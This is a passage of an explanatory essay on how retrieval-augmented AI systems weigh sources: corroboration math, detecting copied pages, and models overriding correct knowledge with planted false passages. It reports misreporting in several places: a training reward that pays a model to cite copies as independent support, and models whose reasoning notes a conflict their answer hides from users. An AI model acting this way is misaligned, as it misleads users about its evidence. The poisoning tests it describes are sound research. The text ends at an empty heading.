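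Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, explain why agreement between documents doesn't show which ones are right. Their method gives each document $i$ a trust score $\tau_i$ between 0 and 1. It adds a penalty of $(\tau_i - \tau_j)^2$ when two documents that support each other have different scores, and $(\tau_i + \tau_j - 1)^2$ when two that contradict each other have scores that don't sum to 1. If three pages give 1931 and three give 1913, scores of 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second incur no penalty, but neither do the reverse scores, so the penalties can separate the two groups without identifying which is right.

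Breaking the tie requires outside information, and Li and Chen use human feedback. If a person marks one of the 1931 pages as reliable, its score rises, as do the scores of the other two, while those of the 1913 pages fall. In one test with feedback on 30% of documents, the share of factual documents among the top five rose from 51% to 92%. The same feedback raised it to only 62% when it wasn't spread to related documents. The test favored the method, because the researchers simulated the feedback from the known answers and also simulated groups of sources that never mixed true documents with false ones. Without those groups, the share still rose to 79%.

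The best reply to the objection is that reliability scores need evidence from outside the source, but that evidence doesn't have to be about the claim in question. Samet's running record supplies evidence of this kind. If the history society has been right about the town hall and the railway station, the system can rely on it for a footbridge that nobody else has written about. Requiring a second source for the footbridge would ignore that record. For the tenancy law, the system doesn't need a track record, because parliament's power to legislate makes the 30-day limit correct.

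An institution can also choose its sources by hand. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answered questions about the European Union ahead of a national referendum on reopening membership talks. One version used about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved. The other searched the web. Expert reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they checked, mostly because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the approved articles far less often, and only for being out of date. Those articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they couldn't cover much of the 2026 debate, and that version declined to answer when they didn't cover a question.

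The researchers also tried giving the web version a list of trusted sites and asking it to prefer them. The share of its citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. A developer who wants a system to use only good sources probably has to enforce that in the search itself.

None of these methods can reveal much about the reliability of a new website by an unknown author. If such a site had the only account of the footbridge, the system would still have to choose between refusing, hedging and naming the page.

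## What a second source adds, and when it adds nothing

Suppose the search for the footbridge finds a second page, a blog about old bridges, that also gives 1931. How much this should raise the system's confidence depends on how often such pages are right and, above all, on where the blogger got the date.

### The value of agreement

Bayes' rule gives the size of the gain. It works with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

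$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the claim has a 20% chance of being true before the search, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that an ordinary web page will contain the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 6. The history society's page then raises the odds to 1.5, which is a 60% chance. If the blogger found the date separately, the blog multiplies the odds by 6 again, to 9, which is a 90% chance.

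If the blogger copied the date from the society, the blog would give 1931 whether or not the bridge opened that year, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that the date is right stays at 60%. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared this kind of check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. His example, in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, is someone who checks a remembered train time by picturing the timetable. The picture is only another memory, so it can't confirm the first one. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

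Usually the system doesn't know whether the blogger copied. If $c$ is the chance of copying, the likelihood ratio of the second page is

$$\frac{c + (1-c) \times 0.6}{c + (1-c) \times 0.1}$$

With an even chance of copying, this comes to only about 1.45. The table shows the results for several cases.

| Evidence for the claim | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% |
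| One ordinary page | 6 | 60% |
| Two pages, the second a copy | 6 | 60% |
| Two pages, 50% chance of a copy | 8.7 | 69% |
| Two pages, 10% chance of a copy | 20 | 83% |
| Two independent pages | 36 | 90% |
| One strong source | 60 | 94% |

If there is an even chance that the second page copied the first, it adds less than a third of what an independent page would. Even a 10% chance reduces its value substantially, because a copy is most likely to mislead when the first page is wrong, which is when a second source matters most.

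The strong source in the last row also reports a true claim with probability 0.6 but reports a false one with probability only 0.01. It is stronger evidence than two independent ordinary pages but slightly weaker than three, which would raise the probability to 98%. So a system with time for one more search should probably look for the council's minutes before another blog. The minutes are likely to be more accurate and less likely to have come from the society's website.

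Two pages can share an error even if neither author has read the other's page. If the society's volunteer and the blogger both misread the same worn plaque on the bridge, their pages rest on the same evidence, and the second adds nothing. The calculation for two independent pages assumes that, if the claim is false, one author's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

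There is usually one right date for a bridge and many wrong ones, so two careful authors will often agree on the right date, but two authors working separately will seldom give the same wrong one. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses this difference to detect copiers.

Dong and colleagues' method for detecting copying compares two sources on everything they both cover. For a test on real data, they set each source's error rate at 20%, the number of possible wrong values for each fact at 100, and the share of its values that a copier copies at 80%. With these settings, each correct value that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared wrong value multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.2.

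Suppose that, before comparing two local history websites, we put the chance that one copies the other at 20%. If they give the same ten dates and all ten are right, the chance rises to about 61%. If they give the same ten dates and one is wrong, it rises to 99.8%. If they agree on nine correct dates and differ on the tenth, it is about 21%.

To detect copying, a program has to identify which values are wrong, but that depends on which sources copied. Dong and colleagues solve this with a program that estimates the true values, estimates which sources copied from which, gives likely copies less weight, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. It doesn't discard a copier's values altogether, because a copier may have checked some of them or added others.

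The test of the method used listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. For 100 books, the test compared each method's answer with the names on the cover.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71% |
| Weighting sources by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and counting similar spellings as partial support | 89% |

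Discounting copies helped more than weighting sources by accuracy. In a simulation where 80% of the sources copied from others, weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a plain vote, which supports the earlier concern about RA-RAG.

A patient deceiver could also exploit a weakness in the method. In a simulated web of 25 sources, even 1,000 deceptive sources that copied everything from one another could not overturn a single true value. Four could overturn one if they were accurate about everything else and copied only 80% of their values, but overturning five true values took more than 700 such sources.

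*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the approach fails when sources copy from a good source, since there are few shared mistakes to find. The history society may well be such a source. If it is right about nearly everything and a dozen blogs copy it, most of what they share will be correct, so the method may count them all as independent, even on the one date the society got wrong. *Data Fusion* (2015) notes that a copier may take only a small part of its material from elsewhere, so a small overlap doesn't prove independence either.

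Someone who has only two pages about one footbridge can't use this method, but a search company could, because it can compare both websites in full.

### How much of the news is copied

Journalists have always reprinted one another's work, often under license. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 200,000 English-language articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019 and looked for near-copies at other outlets.

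Their detector breaks the start of each article into runs of five consecutive words. For two articles with sets of runs $A$ and $B$, it estimates

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of runs that both contain, divided by the number that either contains. It links the articles if the result is at least 0.6. By this test, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was almost certainly higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies had lost their partners.

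Metales and colleagues labelled a sample of 150 linked pairs by why the articles matched, with the help of an AI assistant, and checked some of the labels themselves. They found that 52 pairs were news agency stories, 40 were stories shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were licensed material such as columns, eight were press releases, and one was an article that an aggregator had republished. The other 27 were false matches, caused by text such as login pages and paywall notices. When the researchers removed such text, most of the false matches disappeared and the 18.9% hardly changed.

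Most copying, then, is ordinary business and not deception. Still, a reader who finds a story in a dozen local papers may have found one reporter's work. Most groups of copies in the sample involved only two outlets, but 165 involved 11 or more.

### What copy detectors miss

The word-run test works on lightly edited reprints. When Metales and colleagues removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% from each of 200 articles, the detector still linked 92% of them to the originals. But changing a single word in the middle of a sentence breaks up to five runs, so a thorough rewording leaves almost nothing to match. When three language models each reworded the 200 articles, the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals.

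The researchers then tried comparing facts in place of wording. Their second test lists the names, dates, numbers and quotations in each article, and calculates what share of the later article's items are new:

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

Here $E(o)$ is the set of items in the earlier article and $E(r)$ the set in the later one. If the result is below 0.4, the later article counts as a copy. Suppose a blog post about the footbridge gives the town, the mayor, the builder, the year and the cost, and only the cost is missing from the society's page. One item in five is new, so the result is 0.2 and the post counts as a copy. If a resident's diary mentions the town and the year but adds the diarist's name, a day in June and the name of the old ferry, the result is 0.6 and the diary counts as separate.

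This test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, a small Microsoft model, 90% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81% of those by Meta's small Llama 3.2. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When the researchers told phi4 to add a few plausible invented details to each article, the test still caught 74% of the rewrites.

The test did far worse on rewriting by people. The researchers found 63 pairs of differently worded articles based on the same source, such as an agency story or press release, and the test flagged only 11 of them (17%). A journalist who reworks a press release usually adds a few names and figures, and the test counts these as signs of separate reporting. Comparing word runs was better at telling these pairs from independent reports, because some journalists had kept long passages of the original. But the threshold of 0.6 would have missed these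 pairs, since the researchers had chosen only pairs with little overlap.

The blogger resembles these journalists more than a language model told to keep every fact. A blogger who copies the date from the history society and adds a description of a visit and the name of a riverside café would probably pass as a second source. Metales and colleagues suggest using the clues that journalists use, such as agency credits, who owns each outlet and how soon one report followed another. For the footbridge, a line at the bottom of the blog thanking the history society would be more useful than either test.

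### Whether models notice copies

A language model given all the pages together might detect that they were copies. Metales and colleagues tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They gave each model a claim with some short news reports of it from invented outlets, and asked it to answer "True" or "False". The table shows the percentage of claims that each model accepted.

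| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical copies | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three different wordings | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

Accepting a claim on one report is not necessarily a mistake. A model that gave the claim a 60% chance of being true, as in the calculation above, would have to answer "True". The models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected when nothing in the reports separates true from false. It is a mistake, however, to change the answer when the second and third reports are reprints, and the two small models often did this. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%,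 and telling it that the reports were one source made no significant difference.

The small models were partly responding to the names of the outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Phi4 was less likely to accept claims when the identical text was attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News than when it was attributed to unknown outlets. This is fairly sensible, since three competing outlets would not normally write the same sentence.

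The note about where the reports came from changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers too much. It should have returned the model to its answers for a single report, which were "True" for 64% of the claims. Instead, the model accepted none, and it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. This is partly because it had to choose between two answers. When the researchers allowed "Unsure", the model chose it for every claim that came with the note. That is a much better answer, and close to what a user would learn from a qualified reply.

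With the third option, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also more cautious about a single report, accepting 11% of the claims and answering that it was unsure about the rest. Its acceptance rose to 59% with three identical copies and to 100% with three differently worded reports, although nothing showed that the outlets had gathered their information separately. Developers can reduce the damage by allowing "I don't know" as an answer, but that alone won't stop a model from treating copies as additional evidence.

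These models are weak by current standards. Llama 3.2 has three billion parameters and phi4 has 14 billion, and the researchers ran both in compressed form. The Gemini models date from 2025, and the Pro version could do very little reasoning before it answered. The experiment also used single sentences, and a real article would have given a model more clues. Metales and colleagues then used a simulation of a model that learns from the news to test whether removing the copies first would help.

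### Ten versions of one argument

When claims are about invented people, a model has only the reports to go on. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used real disputes, on which models already leaned toward one answer. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 passages from web pages on both sides.

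For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each model passages that contradicted its original answer, adding more until the answer changed or the model had ten passages. In one condition each passage came from a different page, and in the other all were paraphrases of one page.

| Model | Changed its answer, different pages | Changed its answer, paraphrases of one page |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
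| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Under Bayes' rule, the paraphrases should have added nothing after the first, but for all four models they changed more answers than the different pages did. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly.

The advantage of paraphrases over different pages depends on the number of passages. In Naphade's plot for Llama 3.1, different pages changed more answers when there were only one or two passages. When different pages did change an answer, it took about 1.3 to 1.5 passages on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 for paraphrases. The comparison may also have slightly favored paraphrases with larger numbers of passages, because the average question in the dataset has fewer than five passages on each side, while a model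 can write any number of paraphrases. If the 200 questions were typical, the paraphrases had more chances to change an answer.

When the models had first seen one passage for each side, repetition mattered less and all of them needed more evidence to change their answers. For Llama 3.1, different pages kept more of their effect than paraphrases did, although in some of the smaller models paraphrases still had more effect. Naphade suggests that search systems deliberately look for pages that disagree.

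Asking a model which passage had most influenced its answer did not work well. Naphade removed each passage in turn to find the one that affected the answer most, then asked Llama 3.1 to name it. The model was right on only 26% of 200 questions. That is better than the roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine passages, but too low for a system to rely on. The test was hard, though, because the full set of passages usually changed this model's answers very little, so the most influential passage may often have had only slightly more effect than the next.

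All four models are now old, and Naphade hid the names and dates of the web pages. Those details might have helped the models spot a common origin. But hiding them doesn't explain the whole problem, because Schuster and colleagues named their sources and still found that repetition could reverse a model's preferences.

### When the shared source is an AI answer

Paraphrasing once took effort, which limited how many versions of a claim one person would publish. Now anyone can ask a chatbot when the footbridge opened, have it turn the answer into an article and publish it. If five people do this, the web has five new pages with different wording and different owners. None is copied from another, but all trace back to the same evidence. If the chatbot later searches the web, it may cite these pages as confirmation of its own earlier answer.

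In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop. They took questions for which ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited web pages, and had a model answer each question ten times from those pages. In the main version, the model then expanded one of its answers into an article, which replaced one of the original pages. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds. In other versions, they replaced all the pages at once or added the new articles to a pool that the system searched.

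In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the answers ended up essentially the same every time. When the question was about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, some names at first appeared in all ten answers and others in only one or two. After five rounds, every streamer was in either all the answers or none. One who had appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was gone.

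A single article by the model could start this process, because the model cited its own articles more than the original pages, even when the researchers controlled for quality. Without such articles, the answers stayed varied.

The simulations exaggerate how fast this would happen on the real web. Two of the three versions assume the search always finds the new articles, and none adds new pages written by people. Druck and Smith also left out factual questions with a single right answer, so the experiment shows opinions narrowing but not errors spreading. They work at Graphite, which tracks prompts for marketing and so has a commercial interest in how AI systems choose what to cite.

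Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of question. For the footbridge, it would probably work faster, since there may be only one original page to outnumber. Methods that look for copying between pages may miss it, because the link between the new pages is an answer that was never published. Someone checking the new pages would have to notice that none gives a source for the date.

### Testing answers for independent support

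The studies so far tested models on evidence that researchers had prepared. Zhao and colleagues examined answers that a working product had given, and built a test to grade them. It asks a series of questions about the main claim in an answer and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the claim cite a real document on the right subject?
2. Does the answer rely on at least two sources for it?
3. Do those sources go back to at least two evidence roots?
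4. If the retrieved documents conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does it report the agreement accurately or, if there is a conflict, say which source holds which view?
6. If there is a conflict, does it weigh the sources sensibly?

The number of websites doesn't matter in the third step. Two reporters who interviewed different witnesses of the same event count as independent sources. A news summary with the phrase "several outlets report" adds no source beyond the reports it summarizes. Signs that reports share a source include identical figures or quotations and phrases like "according to AP".

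Each answer's label is the number of the step it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The table shows the results for the 256 answers mentioned earlier, which came from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. The last two columns come from an experiment in which the researchers used the test to train a model.

| Label | Where the answer failed | Training reward | Yuanbao answers (256) | Before training (512) | After training (512) |
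|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 0 | 23 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | One source | 1/6 | 4 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Several sources, one root | 2/6 | 85 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Ignored a conflict | 3/6 | 32 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Misreported agreement or conflict | 4/6 | 25 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Weighed sources badly | 5/6 | 2 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | Nowhere | 1 | 85 | 25 | 50 |

In 85 Yuanbao answers (33.2%), the corroboration was false (label 3) because the answer cited two or more links that all went back to one root source. Only four answers cited a single source. On this evidence, a rule that applied only to answers with one link would miss 85 of the 89 answers whose support went back to one root. The answers were mostly in Chinese and came from one service, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

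Newer models can apply this test fairly well when they have the documents and detailed instructions. The best open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled 86.6% of 1,160 test answers exactly right. The small Qwen3-4B scored 38.3% before training and 83.9% after. The researchers altered documents and answers to create these cases and kept only those where leading models reproduced the intended verdict. Real pages, where journalists have reworked a press release, could be much harder.

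Zhao and colleagues then used the trained Qwen3-4B to train Qwen3-8B to write better-supported answers. They converted each label $y$ into a reward of $(y-1)/6$. The retrieved documents stayed fixed, so the model could improve only by using them better. On 512 questions, the average label from a separate and much stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The number of answers that cited at least two independent roots rose from 161 to 316, so the model had clearly not been using good evidence already in its retrieved documents.

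However, the reward has a bad effect on claims with only one source. Suppose the search finds the history society's page and three blogs that copied it. A refusal contains no claim to cite, so it would presumably earn nothing. A qualified answer, one that names the society and says the search found no other source, earns 1/6, the same as a flat assertion with one link. Citing the three blogs as further support earns 2/6. An answer that cites all four pages and explains that the blogs repeat the society's date also earns 2/6, so the explanation adds nothing to the reward. If independent sources supported the date and another contradicted it, an answer that ignored the contradiction would earn 3/6, three times as much as the honest answer from one source.

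The results in the table fit these incentives. After training, answers that cited a single source fell from 42 to 4, while those with false corroboration rose from 123 to 172. The totals don't show how individual answers changed, but many of the new cases of false corroboration probably came from answers that had cited nothing before, which would be some improvement. Still, this training gives a model no incentive to tell users that it found only one source, and some incentive to cite a copy of that source as a second one.

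Zhao and colleagues recognize the risk and define an "honest ceiling" for each question, the highest label a truthful answer could get from the available documents. If all the support traces back to one source, the ceiling is 3, and a higher label means either the judge made a mistake or the model has learned to present copies as confirmation. They describe grouping the test questions by ceiling to check for such inflation, but don't report the results. They also say the test measures only how well an answer uses its documents, and that developers should combine it with a check for correctness.

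An honest answer that rests on one source therefore can't score well under the present reward, and neither can a correct answer from a staff handbook, even though it needs no second source. A developer could fix this by giving full marks to any answer that reaches its ceiling, the best label its documents can justify, provided that it also tells the reader when the support traces back to one source. The test already does something similar at its last step, where an answer passes if it says the evidence is too weak to settle a conflict.

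## How far models over-trust a single document

Suppose a model learned in training that Laika, a Soviet dog, was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and a search then finds a page that names a monkey. If the model repeats the page's claim, it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In the footbridge case, however, the model never learned the date, and its only source is the history society's page. It may reasonably accept that page's date, since nothing it learned in training contradicts it.

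Researchers can test whether a false passage overrides a model's correct answer by first asking each question without any documents. If the model answers correctly and then switches to a wrong answer after reading the passage, the passage has overridden the original answer. If it couldn't answer on its own, repeating the false claim shows only that it relied on the passage.

### When the model already knows the answer

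*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often a document overrides a model's own answer, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each question came with one document containing the answer, which the researchers altered by different amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names to three degrees: Bob Green might become Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle or the absurd Blob Lawnface.

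The table shows what six models of the time did when either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both. In the remaining cases, they mostly gave the right answer.

| Model | Followed a false document despite knowing the answer | Kept a wrong answer despite a correct document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
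| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine, which is 30 mg in the reference document. GPT-4o's own answer, 20 mg, was wrong. It kept that answer when altered versions of the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted 45 mg. Models are therefore most likely to repeat plausible errors, which readers are also least likely to notice.

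Confidence only partly protected the models from over-trusting a document. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the words of its own answer. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and subject.

GPT-4o also gave up fewer of its correct answers for the false document when the researchers added four related documents to the altered one. The share fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, but the model then followed correct documents slightly less often.

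#### Clean, misleading and mixed passages

In most searches, only some of the passages are wrong. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested this situation with 100 factual questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o got 74 right and the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 49. Each model then answered again with three passages, and only the questions it had first got right were counted. The correct passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the false ones in the style of an encyclopedia.

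The parametric override rate is the share of these known answers that the model then got wrong.

| Passages shown | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One false, two correct | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two false, one correct | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers without seeing any false passages. One false passage in three raised the total by only three, to 31. The study is therefore weak evidence that one false passage among good ones does much harm, and better evidence that reading almost anything can make the model lose a correct answer. Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia passages, which a program had selected, were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant.

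Judging by the confidence scores, these seem to have been different kinds of error. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). With one false passage, the average was 1.17 higher for GPT-4o and 0.87 higher for Llama than when they answered wrongly from correct passages. With three false passages, it was 1.61 higher for GPT-4o and 1.59 higher for Llama.

Since no score can exceed 2, GPT-4o's 28 wrong answers when all the passages were correct must have averaged below 0.4, so at least 17 of them must have scored 0. Correct but unhelpful passages mostly made the model unsure, while false ones made it confidently wrong. In one example, a model changed its figure for the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion without any sign of doubt.

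#### Models of 2026

Newer models still give up correct answers when search results contradict them. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 questions and rewrote the results to contain a wrong answer. When that answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models repeated it 68.0% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they did so 56.4% of the time. All 14 knew that the answer to one question was Laika, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

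The researchers also tried GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on a smaller set of questions. These stronger models gave up between 33.3% and 40.0% of their correct answers. This is near the better end of the 2024 results, although the tests differ too much to measure progress. The newer test was harsher in one respect, because an agent that searched again could find several altered results that agreed on the same false answer.

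Reasoning before answering seems to help. It cut the larger Qwen3 model's override rate from 66.4% to 44.1% and the smaller one's from 75.2% to 38.5%. *IRB* (2026), a method for generating factual tests, also found reasoning models more reliable when they could answer correctly on their own but the search had returned the wrong documents.

A model's reasoning can mention a conflict that its answer omits. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated a planted answer from a search, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. A developer who wants qualified answers may therefore need to train the model to disclose conflicts that already appear in its reasoning.

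### When the model knows nothing

Lai and Huang (2026) separate the two cases most clearly in *FutureBench*. They asked models questions about news events and gave each model one passage, with no named source, that stated a false answer. They warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked each model for the answer it believed. The table shows how often five models repeated the false answer. The first two columns cover events from before the models' training data ended, split by whether the model had answered correctly without the passage.

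| Model | Knew the answer | Didn't know the answer | Event after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 94.0% | 94.1% |

Prior knowledge gave every model some protection, and it gave GPT-5.1 and o4-mini a good deal. The questions in the last column are closest to the footbridge case, because the models could answer at most 10% of them on their own. They also resemble Germain's invented hot-dog contest.

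When given a passage about recent events, models repeated its answer at similar rates whether it was true or false. GPT-5.1 answered correctly from 86.9% of the true passages and gave the false answer from 92.0% of the false ones, so its agreement with a passage was almost useless for judging whether the passage was right.

The models had little basis for judging the passages, which were all written in the same style and gave no clues about their origin. The instructions also allowed only a bare answer or a fixed phrase for "not supported", so the models could not add a qualifier such as "according to one report". The experiment therefore measures how often models accept a lone passage, but not whether they would have disclosed that it was the only one.

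Metales and colleagues found large differences between models in how readily they accepted a single report, but a test's format can matter just as much. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each question without saying where it came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, on a mix of questions they could and couldn't answer.

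In a related version, the prompt first reminded the model of its earlier answer. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of the others, so knowing the answer did not protect it. A model may take an unexplained sentence in a user's message as something the user wants it to assume. When the instructions said that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%. These models can resist a false document on a subject they know, but whether they do depends largely on the instructions.

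That helps little when the model has no relevant knowledge. With the same instructions, Claude followed the false sentence 11.8% of the time for the most obscure subjects and never for the most popular ones.

### When models ignore a correct document

A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by keeping a wrong answer after reading the right one. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test about medical questions, defines the two failures as a pair of probabilities:

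$$\text{neglect} = P(\text{wrong with a correct document} \mid \text{wrong without it})$$

$$\text{misled} = P(\text{wrong with a false document} \mid \text{right without it})$$

Early research suggested that models often ignored the document they were given. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues in which models did so about 47% of the time. But the researchers had replaced the correct name in each document with a wrong one, so the 47% may well include correct answers.

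DynamicQA, a 2024 dataset by Marjanović and colleagues, includes facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Documents changed models' answers less readily on these facts than on stable ones. Jeripity Venkata reports that resistance to the document had a correlation of magnitude 0.27 with whether a fact changes over time, compared with 0.10 for the popularity of the subject. Neither correlation is strong, but the pattern is awkward for AI search because changing facts are a main reason to search.

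In newer results, models ignored a correct document far less often than they trusted a wrong one. In ClashEval, models kept their own wrong answer despite seeing a correct document only 4% to 7% of the time. Six models tested by Yang and colleagues averaged 94.2% accuracy when the search results were correct. These models also repeated planted answers more often for fast-changing facts than for stable ones, probably because they knew fewer of the fast-changing answers.

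The problem hasn't disappeared, though. The six models that Lai and Huang tested failed to give the right answer 13% to 28% of the time when given a true passage about an event after their training. Some of those failures were refusals, and some may have been due to faults in the passages or the automated grading. *MemoReason* (2026) compared questions about real documents with questions about fictional versions of them. When the text stated the answer but the answer differed between the versions, all nine models did worse on the fictional one, six of them significantly. This suggests that the models read less reliably when they couldn't draw on familiar facts.

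### Why a remedy for one failure can worsen the other

A page that contradicts a model's memory may be a hoax or a correction, and the contradiction alone doesn't show which. A rule that gives more weight to memory will therefore make the model reject corrections along with hoaxes.

Wu and colleagues tried a remedy in which the model answered each question with and without the document. A program ranked each answer's confidence against other answers produced the same way, then kept the answer with the higher rank. When the document conflicted with the model's own answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It followed false documents about 21% of the time instead of 61%, but it kept its own wrong answer over a correct document about 17% of the time, up from 4%.

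These results give equal weight to conflicts where the document is wrong and conflicts where the model is wrong, but on the web one kind could be much more common than the other. The table applies GPT-4o's rates to 1,000 conflicts and leaves out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's memory.

| False documents in 1,000 conflicts | Errors before the remedy | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
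| 500 | 325 | 192 |
| 250 | 183 | 181 |
| 100 | 98 | 174 |

The remedy works well if half of the documents are false, makes no difference if a quarter are, and nearly doubles the errors if only a tenth are. A model should almost always follow the current tenancy law over its older memory of the deadline, but should almost always keep its remembered answer when an anonymous page about Laika contradicts it. No fixed balance between memory and documents suits both cases, so the system also has to assess how reliable the source is.

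One instruction telling the model to check the passage made both failures worse. Lai and Huang asked models to verify that a passage was sufficient, consistent and relevant, and to use it as the main basis for the answer. On events from before GPT-5.1's training ended, this raised the share of false answers it repeated from 42.7% to 74.8%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. A well-written false passage can easily pass a check for consistency and relevance, and the instruction told the model to prefer the passage to its own knowledge.

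A different instruction did much better. It warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On questions GPT-5.1 could answer alone, it repeated 12.9% of the false answers instead of 33.1%, and its accuracy with true passages hardly changed. So a model with good knowledge of the subject doesn't have to lose accuracy with true passages in order to reject false ones. On the most recent events, about which o4-mini knew very little, the same instruction reduced false answers only from 82.3% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

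Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with web searches. Telling six models to compare the results with what they already knew reduced the share of planted answers they repeated from 75.4% to 67.6%, but also lowered their accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to search again when results seemed wrong reduced the share only to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy. This instruction might help more on the real web, where a second search could find an unaltered page.

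Some developers instead tell the model to answer only from the documents. This stops it from filling gaps with invented facts, but also keeps it from using what it learned in training. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that could answer 83.7% of questions without any documents. When given this rule and three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 cases.

### What one hospital's handbook can hide

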